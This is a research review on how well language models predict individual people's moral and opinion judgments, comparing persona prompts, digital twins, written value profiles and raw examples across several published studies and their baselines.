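Suppose Ruth rates a case of assisted suicide at +2 and Paul rates it at −2. A model that predicts 0 for both matches their average exactly but is two points off for each of them. If Ruth and Paul swapped all their ratings, every average would stay the same, and so would the model's correlation with the averages. A correlation of 0.97 therefore shows that a model can distinguish bad acts from good ones, but not that it can predict how Ruth's and Paul's ratings of the same act differ.

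The error of an impersonal prediction has two parts. If a model makes one prediction per case and a researcher compares it with many individuals, then

average squared error = (predicted average − true average)² + variance among people.

In the scenarios used by Dillion and colleagues, the standard deviation among participants averaged between 1.3 and 1.4 points, which makes the variance about 1.8. Adding GPT-5's squared error of 1.00 in predicting the averages gives an expected squared error of about 2.8 in predicting an individual. Nearly two thirds of that error would come from differences between people. A better model of average opinion could remove GPT-5's error on the averages, but only information about the person can reduce the rest. Even that information can't remove all of it, because some of it is inconsistency within each person.

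### Predicting how much people disagree

Researchers have often tested whether a model has information about the range of opinion by asking it the same question hundreds of times and treating its varied answers as a simulated population. Dillion and colleagues found this to be one of the worst methods. Models did better when the prompt asked directly for the share of people who would choose each rating, or for the average and standard deviation. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation for each scenario correlated at 0.53 with the real values. Models therefore have some information about which cases divide people, but little of it shows when they answer as a single respondent.

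The gap is larger for real dilemmas. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a model retell each story in neutral terms so that the tested models would be less likely to recognize it. They prompted each model as many times as there were human verdicts on the dilemma, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. The GPT models were off by 25 percentage points on average and the Claude models by 28. A mixed panel of models came closest, at 22 points.

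Those averages combine easy and hard dilemmas. The models' verdicts matched the commenters' where nearly all commenters agreed, but the GPT models were off by about 34 points where commenters split almost evenly, because even the best models often returned the same verdict nearly every time. The models' reasons were also less varied than the commenters'. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they cited, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' top ten.

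Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap by varying the values in the prompt. They counted how often commenters appealed to each of 60 values on a given topic, drew a few values at random in those proportions, and told the model to judge the dilemma with those values in mind. Repeating this for each simulated commenter reduced the average error from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most disputed dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas, the average error fell from 24 to 11.

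Part of that improvement could come from randomness. If commenters split 50–50, anything that makes a model's verdicts vary will bring its share of "acceptable" verdicts closer to theirs, and a coin flip would match them almost perfectly. However, the same sampling procedure brought no improvement when the researchers replaced their 60 values with the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a framework from psychology that includes care, loyalty and authority, so the specific values seem to have mattered. The method predicts only how many people will say "acceptable". Nobody checked whether a commenter who appeals to loyalty gives the same verdict as the model when its prompt includes loyalty.

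### Persona prompts on moral questions

A persona prompt can change a model's moral verdicts in a consistent direction. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) invented 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Four models were given these personas and judged 131 everyday dilemmas, chosen because they had divided human annotators. The models rated who was more to blame, the narrator or the other people involved. Ideology and personality had the strongest effects, and social class had no significant effect. The models blamed the narrator least when given libertarian-left personas and most when given authoritarian-right ones.

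These shifts broadly resemble the differences psychologists have found between groups of people, which is the main evidence for persona prompts. But the shifts were small compared with the models' defaults. In three of the four models, every persona group blamed the narrator more than the human annotators did on average. And because the personas didn't describe real people, the experiment can't show whether a persona brings a prediction closer to a particular person's verdict. A model could predict the average difference between conservatives and liberals exactly and still be wrong about Ruth, who may disagree with everyone else in her Methodist congregation about euthanasia.

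To compare personas with real people, Dillion and colleagues sampled 500 participants from each of the 32 countries in the family survey and gave Llama-3.3-70B each participant's sex, age, country, education, employment, religion, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Across 547,419 answers, the model's predictions correlated with the participants' actual answers at 0.28. The mean squared error was 1.84, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4 points.

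That 0.28 pools all questions, countries and individuals, so part of it comes from predicting that some statements are more popular than others, or that Swedes and Filipinos answer differently, rather than from telling individuals apart. Dillion and colleagues also computed the correlation across the 36 questions within each participant's answers, and it too averaged 0.28. Predicting the average answer to each question for everyone would also have produced a positive correlation of this kind. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the personas added.

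On the Reddit dilemmas, personas did not help much even with predicting the overall split. Russo and colleagues gave models ages and genders sampled from what commenters had disclosed about themselves, and the error was about the same as the Claude models' 28 points. The GPT models did better without a persona.

A further risk is persona collapse, in which a model gives similar answers for personas that should differ. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tests for this with several tasks, including one in which a model rates two possible actions in a dilemma. That task assigns the model a persona but also tells it to be an impartial third-person observer. A model following the second instruction may set the persona aside, so similar answers may partly reflect the instructions.

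### Digital twins

The most thorough persona prompts create digital twins, which are language models that answer as a specific real person based on extensive information about that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. It used an existing panel, Twin-2K-500, whose members had spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions covering demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, well-known reasoning biases, and purchases at various prices. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. They then gave GPT-4.1 each person's original answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and had it answer the new questions as that person.

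Before collecting the data, the researchers had registered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or to apply for a particular job. They measured individual accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale,

averaged over people. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also computed, for each outcome, the correlation across people. The comparison conditions were random answers, an "empty persona" whose prompt was identical for everyone, and a prompt with only 14 demographic facts.

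| Prediction | Individual accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins' accuracy of about 0.75 is less impressive when compared with the rows above, where random answers already reach 0.63. The empty persona, which contains no information about the person, accounts for 0.105 of the 0.119 difference, and the survey answers add the other 0.014. This gain is statistically significant, but demographics alone provide most of it, and the remaining 0.002 difference between the full twins and demographics alone is not significant.

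The average of real people's answers to each question would be a stronger impersonal baseline than the empty persona, which is only the model's own guess at a typical answer. Ahn and colleagues found that a language model given personal data was less accurate than that average in all four of their datasets, so the twins' small advantage over the empty persona might well disappear in a comparison with the average.

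The correlation across people does rise, from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with all the survey answers, so the extra information helps the model rank people. (The empty persona's correlation isn't zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.) Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose Ruth answers 2 and Paul answers 4. If they have similar demographics, a demographic prompt might predict 3 for both, while their full twins might predict 3 for Ruth and 5 for Paul. Every prediction is one point off, but the full twins get the order right. For one outcome, a person's sense of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

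Still, a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to less than 4% of the variance between people, close to the 4 to 5% that Ahn and colleagues measured.

#### Moral and political questions

Few of the 164 outcomes are moral judgments about particular cases. The studies covered perceptions of fairness and attitudes to hiring algorithms, but also luxury goods, creativity and the use of streaming services. Peng and colleagues don't give a separate score for moral questions. In their analysis by subject, correlations were higher than average for questions about conflict and prosocial behavior, but lower for political questions and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than the other, as is true in many moral cases.

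The twins also erred in consistent directions. They were more likely than the people they represented to agree that people are fair and can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They were more accurate for participants with more education and income and for political moderates. If the same holds for moral verdicts, twins will be least accurate for people whose views are far from the center, for whom the majority's verdict is also a poor guess.

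#### Reduced spread

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closest to the demographic personas' answers (an average distance of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1), followed by the empty persona's (0.175) and the real people's (0.252). Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins depart too little from the model's default, and that when they do, they rely heavily on demographic stereotypes.

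Reduced spread is a serious fault in a simulated population because it makes a divided public look united, but it is not necessarily a fault in a predictor of individuals. A predictor with limited information should stay near the average. If its information correlates at r with people's answers, the predictions with the lowest squared error have a standard deviation r times that of the answers. At a correlation of 0.2, the predictions would have a fifth of the spread of the answers. Spreading the predictions out to match the answers would make them less accurate, unless the extra spread came from better information about each person's views.

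For choices between two options, the same logic can eliminate the spread. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* includes a vaccine scenario that psychologists use to measure omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from failing to act. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did, depending on the model. Twins that almost all accept are hardly better than a baseline that always predicts the majority choice, because they would be right about most of the people who accept but wrong about nearly everyone who refuses.

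#### A newer model or a shorter description

Peng and colleagues also tested other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 that they fine-tuned on the panel's data, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on human behavior in experiments. None clearly beat GPT-4.1, whose best setting reached an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Stronger models have appeared since, and they may predict better from the same answers.

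The researchers also replaced the 128,000 characters of answers with a summary about a tenth as long. For example, it gave a person's percentile on each personality trait instead of the 44 answers behind the scores. The twins performed about as well with the summary, although the full answers had produced little person-specific gain to begin with. The percentiles also included information missing from the person's raw answers, namely how that person compared with the rest of the panel.

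### Low error from a default answer

A study of personality shows how a model's predictions can seem to reflect a particular person when they don't. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had each model complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user. The researchers used the answers to score each user from 1 to 5 on the "Big Five" traits, such as openness and agreeableness, and compared these scores with the users' real ones. For comparison, they also ran the same procedure without any posts and drew scores at random from the distribution in a large earlier survey.

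For openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 with the posts, compared with 0.68 for randomly drawn scores. But its error without the posts was 0.58, so the posts account for only 0.08 of that 0.18 difference. Two of the small models had an error of 0.47 without any posts, lower than GPT-4's error with them.

Random draws are a weak baseline. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, always guessing the average gives a mean error of about 0.80σ. Drawing a guess at random from the same distribution gives about 1.13σ, because the guess varies as well as the person's score. A predictor can therefore beat random draws by 29% by guessing the average for everyone.

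Average error also hides which users a model predicts badly. When Di Cursi and colleagues divided users by their real scores, GPT-4's error for openness was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The sample's median openness was 4.25 out of 5, so a model that gave nearly everyone a high score would produce much the same pattern.

The posts reduced error in some cases. When the whole questionnaire was in one prompt, they lowered Llama 3.1's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68. Without the posts, though, the model did far worse than random draws, which had an error of 0.75, so the posts may have done little more than move it away from a bad default. The 2026 study also used older models, GPT-4 and small open ones, so its error figures may not apply to current models.

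The experiment did not test moral views, which may be easier or harder to infer from Facebook posts than personality is. But the pattern in its errors is still relevant, because a predictor of moral verdicts could also achieve a low average error by being right about typical people. Splitting the results by how unusual each person's views are would reveal this.

### The case for richer descriptions

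Park and colleagues' simulations, which used detailed self-reports, gave the best results for personas. On the General Social Survey, their best simulation was about 13 points more accurate than choosing the most common answer to each question, and it beat a model that had only demographics by nearly as much. The 13-point gain is two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the rate at which participants agreed with their own earlier answers. In an earlier analysis from the same project, which Peng and colleagues summarize, simulations built from two-hour interviews predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own.

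Peng and colleagues raise two doubts about such figures. First, the interviews may have overlapped with the test questions. If Ruth explains her views on abortion in an interview and the survey then asks about abortion, the twin only has to find the answer in the transcript. That is a useful skill, but it differs from predicting her verdict on a case she has never discussed. Second, well-known surveys and experiments may appear in a model's training data. Consistent with this, their own twins showed a strong default effect (a preference for whichever option is preselected) in a classic experiment but none in a new version of it.

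Accuracy expressed as a percentage of people's own consistency also needs a baseline. The first study of the Twin-2K-500 panel reported that its twins were 72% accurate, or 88% of the participants' retest accuracy, but did not compare them with demographic personas. In the later studies by Peng and colleagues, the empty persona was 98% as accurate as the full twins. A figure like 88% could therefore depend very little on information about the individual. This objection does not apply to the 13-point gain, because Park and colleagues measured it against demographics. That gain can also be compared with the majority's answer.

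The two projects may have had different results because their descriptions of people contained different information. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tested the effect of this information by varying what the prompt included about members of the Twin-2K-500 panel and predicting their answers to a personality questionnaire. Twins given only the measures most closely related to the traits in question did nearly as well as twins given everything, and both did better than twins given only demographics. The 500 questions behind the twins in *Funhouse Mirrors* were about personality, reasoning and money, so they may not have been relevant to many of the new outcomes. They also seem poorly suited to predicting how Ruth judges a friend who breaks a promise.

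Relevant information was not always enough for accurate predictions of how people differ. On 17 reasoning and pricing tasks, the same study found accuracies of 68 to 72%, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. The researchers then corrected the twins' personality answers with data from a sample of real participants. Shifting the predictions for each question to match the human average removed most of the error in average trait scores but hardly changed the correlations across people. This is expected, since adding the same number to everyone's prediction can't change their order. A twin can therefore gain accuracy from data about other people without better predicting how the person it represents differs from them.

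### Starting from measured values

If relevance matters most, a questionnaire about values should be a better basis for predicting moral judgments than one about personality or prices. Psychologists often use the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which contains 57 short descriptions of people and asks respondents how similar each person is to them. The answers produce scores for 19 values, including achievement, tradition and caring for others. Subtracting a respondent's average from each score makes it positive for values that matter more to her than most and negative for those that matter less.

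Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used these scores to adapt a model's advice. They had scores for 959 Americans and selected 152 people with very different priorities. A language model wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict, each ending in a request for advice. For every request, another model rated how relevant each value was (0, 0.5 or 1), and the researchers multiplied this rating by the person's own score:

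priority of a value = personal score × relevance to the request.

Suppose Ruth has scores of +1.0 for caring, +0.6 for tradition and −0.8 for achievement, and she asks whether to accept a promotion that would take her away from her elderly mother. If caring and achievement are fully relevant and tradition is half relevant, the priorities are +1.0 for caring, +0.3 for tradition and −0.8 for achievement. The model is then prompted to emphasize caring and tradition in its advice and give less weight to achievement.

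The researchers scored the advice by having a separate model rate how strongly it expressed each relevant value, then computing the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.131 with no personal information and practically the same, 0.133, with age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity. A description of all 19 values raised it to 0.292, and the selected values alone raised it to 0.372. The best method, which combined the selected values with small add-on sets of parameters that the researchers had trained to favor particular values, reached 0.522. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the order was the same but the correlations were lower, from 0.064 with no information to 0.354 with the selected values.

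These numbers aren't comparable with the correlations in the twin studies. The model received Ruth's values and was scored on expressing them, so a high score shows that it followed the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that predicting users' choices is not their goal, and they never compare the advice with what the 152 people would have decided. When they asked other participants to check the ratings, these readers rated the selected values only slightly higher in the personalized advice than in the ordinary advice (4.62 against 4.44 on a six-point scale), and their ratings correlated at 0.48 with the model's.

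The results contain another sign that a model's default is strong. Advice was easiest to adapt for people whose leading values were social, such as tolerance and concern for others, and hardest for people who prioritized power, status or achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's cautious, prosocial tendencies are the cause. Such a default already suits people with social values, so those who prioritize power, status or achievement need the personal information more, yet they benefit less from it.

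Even someone who knew Ruth's values perfectly might not be able to predict her verdict. Two people who both put caring first can disagree about whether it requires Ruth to stay with her mother or to earn enough to pay for a good nurse. Researchers could use the scenarios to find out how often this happens, because each comes with two short answers that express opposing values. If the people who completed the questionnaire also said which answer they preferred, researchers could compare predictions from their values with the majority's preference on the same scenarios.

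## Benchmarks on stored ratings: written profiles against raw examples

Demographics and answers about unrelated topics do little to help a language model predict how someone will judge a new case. The person's earlier judgments should be more relevant, and a researcher can put either a summary of them or the judgments themselves in the prompt. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* compares these two approaches most directly. Its researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, took six existing datasets that record who gave each rating, hid some of each rater's answers, and tried to predict the hidden answers from the rest.

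### The procedure

Suppose a rater has judged 40 online comments as hateful or not. The researchers randomly split these ratings into one set for describing the rater and another for testing, perhaps 22 and 18. The size of the first set is also random, from two ratings to all but two, and averages about half the total.

A language model then turns the 22 ratings into a value profile. The researchers prompt it for a bulleted list of values or beliefs that the rater may have, general enough to apply to other situations. It may speculate as long as the list is exhaustive. One profile includes the lines "Focus on intent rather than impact" and "Narrow definition of toxicity". The researchers tried three models as profile writers: Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 27 billion, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They did not train any of them for the task, partly so that the profiles would remain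 readable English.

A second model, the decoder, receives the profile and a new comment and gives a probability for each possible rating. It uses the profile as an executor uses a list of principles. The decoder is also a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, but the researchers fine-tuned this one. They trained it on half of the raters to predict each rater's remaining answers from their profile, then tested it on the other half. They repeated the experiment with five random divisions of the raters.

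They then trained separate decoders that received no information about the rater, the rater's demographics, or between 1 and 32 of the rater's actual ratings instead of the profile. They trained each decoder on the same kind of prompt used in its test. The version with raw ratings therefore had an advantage over ordinary few-shot prompting, because fine-tuning had already taught the model how a person's ratings relate to one another.

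### What the decoder learns without personal data

The decoder without personal data still learns from other people's ratings. If 70% of raters call a comment hateful, it minimizes its loss by giving "hateful" a probability of 70% for everyone. It learns majority opinion this way, along with the task and the rating scale, so a profile or examples can improve on its predictions only by adding information beyond these.

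How well the decoder learns majority opinion depends on the dataset. OpinionQA, an American survey dataset, has only 77 questions and about 10,000 respondents, so the decoder can learn how people divide on each question. The hate speech dataset has 37,000 ratings of 19,000 comments, about two per comment, so the decoder has to infer from a comment's wording how people in general would react. This makes it a weaker substitute for a majority baseline for each comment.

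Even so, the decoder without personal data is a much stricter baseline than always giving the most common rating in the whole dataset. It is right 52.0% of the time on OpinionQA and 70.5% on hate speech, compared with 39.7% and 55.4% for the most common rating.

### Examples first, profiles second

The six datasets differ greatly in size.

| Dataset | What people rated | Options | Items | Raters | Ratings |
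|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion questions | 2–6 | 77 | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hate speech | Online comments | 2 | 19,000 | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 3 | 990 | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Morality of actions | 3 | 31,000 | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas | UK opinion questions | 7 | 1,100 | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Preferred chatbot response | 2 | 8,000 | 1,400 | 8,000 |

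On the four large datasets, raw examples gave the most accurate predictions. The table below shows accuracy on unseen raters with Gemini's profiles and with the largest number of examples (16 for DICES, 32 for the others). The last column gives the share of the examples' usable information that the profiles preserved.

| Dataset | No information | Demographics | Profile | Examples | Share preserved |
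|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
| DICES | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 59.2% | none available | 77.3% | 77.9% | 94% |

Profiles came within 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points of the examples' accuracy. On hate speech, they reached 98% of that accuracy, but they improved on the decoder without personal data by only 4.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the examples. That is 74% of the improvement, close to the profiles' 76% share of the usable information.

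Demographics barely changed accuracy on hate speech and DICES, which fits the results for persona prompts. They helped more on OpinionQA because it asks political questions. Ideology alone raised accuracy there from 52.0% to 59.2%. Demographics and a profile together reached 62.4% and contained as much usable information as 32 of the person's answers.

Neither profiles nor examples were clearly better on the two small datasets. On Habermas, eight examples raised accuracy from 24.8% to 27.9%, and profiles raised it to 25.8%. On PRISM, profiles did better than eight examples (60.4% against 58.0%). They appeared to preserve 220% of the usable information in the examples, but the figure is that high only because the examples provided almost none. The researchers put little weight on either result because a decoder trained on so few ratings may not have learned the task properly.

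### How many examples a profile is worth

The preserved shares somewhat overstate how much information the profiles keep. The profile writer received every rating in a rater's first set, but the decoder received at most 32 of them as examples, and at most 16 in DICES. A DICES rater contributed about 400 ratings on average, so a typical profile summarized about 200. Those profiles had only 71% of the usable information in 16 or fewer raw ratings, and the share would probably be lower if they were compared with all 200.

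On three of the datasets, a profile helped the decoder about as much as four to eight raw examples. On hate speech, a profile lowered the decoder's average loss by 0.060, compared with 0.047 for four raw ratings and 0.069 for eight. On DICES, a profile also helped more than four examples but less than eight, and on OpinionQA it matched eight. ValuePrism was the only dataset where a profile helped as much as 16 examples. If Ruth's verdicts behaved like the ratings in the first three datasets, a summary of all twenty would help a trained decoder about as much as six or eight of them pasted into the prompt.

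A side experiment suggests one thing the profiles may leave out, though the study does not establish this. The researchers trained decoders to predict the written justifications that raters in the Habermas dataset gave for their answers. Examples improved these predictions, but profiles did not. Some raters begin every justification with the same phrase, a habit that examples show but a list of values would omit. Raters may have similar habits in how they use a scale, such as avoiding its middle option. However, Habermas was the smallest dataset, so the decoder may have had too little data to learn to use profiles.

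### Better writers, better profiles

A profile can also lose information because the model that wrote it misread the ratings. The three models that wrote profiles varied widely in the share of usable information they preserved.

| Profile writer | OpinionQA | Hate speech | DICES | ValuePrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 43% | 18% | −14% | 72% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 76% | 33% | −36% | 78% |
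| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 76% | 71% | 94% |

On DICES, the decoder predicted ratings worse with profiles from either Gemma model than with no information about the rater. The larger model's profiles lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 69.9%. The decoder trained on only 80 of the 160 raters, so it may have learned chance connections between the wording of their profiles and their ratings. With enough training data, it would learn to ignore useless profiles.

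Gemma's profiles lost most of the information about how people judge hate speech, but Gemini's profiles of the same people, written from the same ratings, kept much of what Gemma's lost. A study that used only Gemma would therefore have overestimated how much is lost by summarizing ratings in writing. All three models that wrote profiles are from 2024, so some of the remaining gap may also be due to the models. Current models would probably write better profiles, but they would probably also get more out of raw examples, so the share of information that profiles preserve could go up or down.

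#### Choosing a profile by testing it

The researchers also tried giving many raters the same profile. They picked 100 profiles at random and used the decoder to measure how well each one predicted each training rater's visible ratings. They then searched for the set of two, four or eight profiles that worked best when each rater was given the most predictive profile in the set. New raters also received whichever profile in the set best predicted their visible ratings.

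On DICES, eight shared profiles preserved 93% of the usable information, while profiles written for each individual preserved 71%. On OpinionQA, the figures were 77% and 74%. A profile based on someone else can therefore predict a rater's judgments better than one written about her, if a program has tested it against her ratings. The writer produced only one individual profile per rater, and nobody checked whether it reproduced her ratings.

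Shared profiles can work this well only where people differ in a few simple ways. On DICES, two shared profiles preserved 60% of the usable information. One described a tolerant rater and the other a rater sensitive to potential harm, so most of the person-specific gain came from knowing little more than how strict someone was. Eight shared profiles preserved only 23% on ValuePrism and 46% on hate speech, where individual profiles preserved 76%.

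### Whether the words control the predictions

Editing a profile is useful only if the decoder responds to its meaning. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* tests this by giving the decoder 100 different profiles for the same item and selecting the two that led to the most different predictions. Gemini then had to match each profile to its prediction. In one example, the action was choosing not to get a vaccine. The decoder predicted "immoral" with 94% probability under a profile that prioritized the collective good, and "moral" with 92% probability under one that prioritized individual liberty.

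Gemini matched the profiles correctly 91.7% of the time on the moral items in ValuePrism, compared with 50% for guessing. On the other datasets, its accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 96.3%. The decoder therefore tends to change its predictions in the direction the profile's wording suggests. But the test used the most contrasting pairs, and a language model did the matching, so the test can't show whether Ruth could foresee the effect of adding a small exception to her profile.

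It also doesn't show that a profile accurately describes the rater. The researchers warn that the profile writer may choose arbitrarily among several sets of values that fit the ratings. They didn't ask raters whether the profiles described them accurately, and list this as future work.

The decoder's probabilities were also well calibrated. About 70% of the predictions it made with 70% confidence were correct. Much of this calibration came from fine-tuning on the task, since Gemma 2 was less well calibrated and less accurate when prompted without it. An ordinary chatbot given a written profile therefore probably won't produce probabilities as reliable as those in the study.

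Calibrated predictions for individuals can also be combined to estimate how much people will disagree about an item. The researchers treated 100 profiles as an imaginary group of raters and calculated how often two of them would agree. On hate speech and ValuePrism, these estimates correlated with the observed agreement but explained less than 20% of its variance, partly because the true rate of agreement is uncertain when only about five raters have judged an item.

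### The moral dataset has no human raters

Of the six datasets, only ValuePrism is about moral judgments. Profiles preserved the largest share of usable information on it, but its "raters" are not people. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, built the dataset from 31,000 short descriptions of situations that people had typed into an online demonstration of a moral-judgment model. For each situation, they had GPT-4 list relevant values, rights and duties and state whether each supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. For example, honesty opposes telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being supports it.

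Human annotators checked a tenth of the data. All three annotators approved 91% of the values, rights and duties and 87% of the labels for support or opposition. They judged whether GPT-4's statements made sense and did not give their own verdicts on the situations.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* then treats each value, right or duty as one rater. The answers for the rater "Honesty" are GPT-4's labels for honesty in all the situations where GPT-4 listed it. The profile writer receives some of those answers and has to describe the values behind them, which in effect means guessing the name of a value from the actions it supports or opposes.

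This rater is much easier to describe than Ruth, because a single value explains all of the rater's answers and already has a name in English. The decoder did better when given that name in place of a profile than when given 32 examples (80.1% correct, compared with 77.9%). There may be no equally good description of a real person.

Artificial raters also never have to weigh one value against another. The "honesty" rater opposes the lie and the "friend's well-being" rater supports it, but Ruth cares about both values and has to decide which matters more in this case. Her verdicts on hard cases depend on such comparisons, and ValuePrism contains none. The 94% figure shows that a language model can recognize a value from its applications, which is only part of summarizing a person's moral judgments.

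The evidence on human raters comes from the other datasets, where profiles preserved 71 to 76% of the usable information. A similar share is plausible for moral verdicts, because ratings of hate speech and toxicity involve moral attitudes, as do many political opinions. But this is an inference from related subjects, and verdicts on a broken promise or a family quarrel may depend more on details of the case, which would make them harder to summarize.

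### Real people's moral choices

*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) comes closer to the missing comparison. Participants read moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian or Spanish and chose which of two actions they would take. Each participant answered either 7 or 30 dilemmas, then completed questionnaires about moral and cultural values and wrote a short self-description. Three small language models predicted the choices from one type of information at a time.

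Averaged over all models and languages, the scores were almost the same for all four types of personal information: 57.0 with the moral questionnaire, 56.8 with the self-description, 55.3 with past choices and 55.2 with the cultural questionnaire. The score is a weighted F1, which balances missed answers against false ones for each option. Random answers would get about 50, and Kumar and Jurgens conclude that even the best result did not differ significantly from chance.

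The small advantage of descriptions over past choices is weak evidence about how written profiles compare with raw examples. The few-shot prompt that Kumar and Jurgens print for a related task contains only one earlier dilemma, while the value-profile study used 16 or 32 ratings. The self-descriptions came from the participants rather than from their choices, so they could include information that the choices lacked. The models were all small, even for 2025, and none were fine-tuned. The experiment mainly shows that small models without fine-tuning can't do much with any of this information.

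*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) collected people's decisions in role-playing games. A language model, instructed to work like an anthropologist, interpreted the decisions and wrote a moral profile of each player. It then used the profiles to predict players' decisions in new scenarios with 81% accuracy. It did better when its interpretation connected a player's decisions with the circumstances, and worse when the interpretation was fragmented. The 81% could be a large improvement over always guessing the most common choice, or no improvement, depending on how often players made that choice.

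None of these studies predicts the same real people's moral verdicts in all three ways: from principles or profiles written from their other verdicts, from those raw verdicts in a prompt, and with a model trained on them. The value-profile study has the right design for the first two, but its moral raters are artificial, and it doesn't train a model on a single rater's answers.

### Profiles written for one question

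A later study outside moral judgment found that summaries can be better than raw data. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give an award to any comment that changes their mind. The task is to use the person's earlier Reddit posts and comments, 784 on average, to predict which comments will earn an award.

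Their system writes a new profile for each opinion. One model writes a search query about the person, such as whether she puts individual autonomy above collective benefit in healthcare. The system retrieves the earlier posts that best match the query, and a second model, which is also given the new opinion, summarizes them. A third model uses the summary to predict whether a comment will change the person's mind.

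Park and colleagues trained the profile writer by having it produce several profiles and rewarding those that led to better predictions. They left the predictor unchanged, whereas in the value-profile study the researchers trained the decoder and left the writer unchanged. Park and colleagues measured the predictions with the F1 score, which is high only if the predictor finds most of the successful comments without wrongly flagging many others.

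| Information about the person | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.346 | 0.328 | 0.253 |
| Raw retrieved posts | 0.295 | 0.418 | 0.132 |
| Profile from an untrained writer | 0.389 | 0.393 | 0.170 |
| Profile from a trained writer | 0.400 | 0.466 | 0.279 |

Profiles from a trained writer beat raw posts with all three predictors. With the strongest Llama model, however, an untrained writer's profiles scored below the raw posts, whichever of six methods was used to choose the posts. Raw posts are also worse evidence than stored ratings, because a Reddit comment may not show how its author responds to arguments, whereas each of Ruth's verdicts is an example of exactly what the predictor has to produce.

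The improvement is smaller on another measure, the probability that the predictor scores a successful comment above an unsuccessful one. Trained profiles raised this from 0.654 to 0.683 with the larger Llama model but lowered it from 0.642 to 0.630 with GPT-4o mini. Some of the gain in F1 may therefore come from changing how often the model predicts success rather than from better information about the person.

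#### Summaries without training

Park and colleagues also tested their method on OpinionQA, with each person's answers to other questions as the history. Llama 3.1 8B was right 43.5% of the time with no personal information. Two general methods for summarizing a person's whole history lowered accuracy to 42.2% and 40.1%, and the trained profiles raised it to 53.1%.

This seems to conflict with the value-profile study, where ordinary summaries of OpinionQA answers raised accuracy by 8 points. But the decoder in that study had learned from thousands of people how profiles relate to answers, and the Llama model had no such training. The drop may also be noise. All the accuracies reported for single runs are multiples of 1/147, which suggests that the test had only 147 answers. If so, the model got two and five fewer answers right with the summaries, and chance could easily explain differences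 that small.

In both studies, summaries were most useful when researchers had trained either the model that wrote them or the model that read them on real outcomes. Which information is useful also depends on the model reading it. Park and colleagues ranked each person's posts by how much they helped each of three predictors. The rankings were almost unrelated, and any two predictors shared only about a quarter of their top five posts. A profile that works well for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

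### Raw examples with more training

Sorensen, who led the value-profile study, later worked with Choi on a system that relies mainly on raw examples and uses no written profiles (*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025). They entered it in a competition to predict how individual people had rated irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical entailment. They first trained a 12-billion-parameter model on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary, then on the competition's own data. To predict a rating, they put the person's demographics in the prompt, followed by as many of the person's earlier ratings as would fit, about 16 to 35 on average. The system won both tasks.

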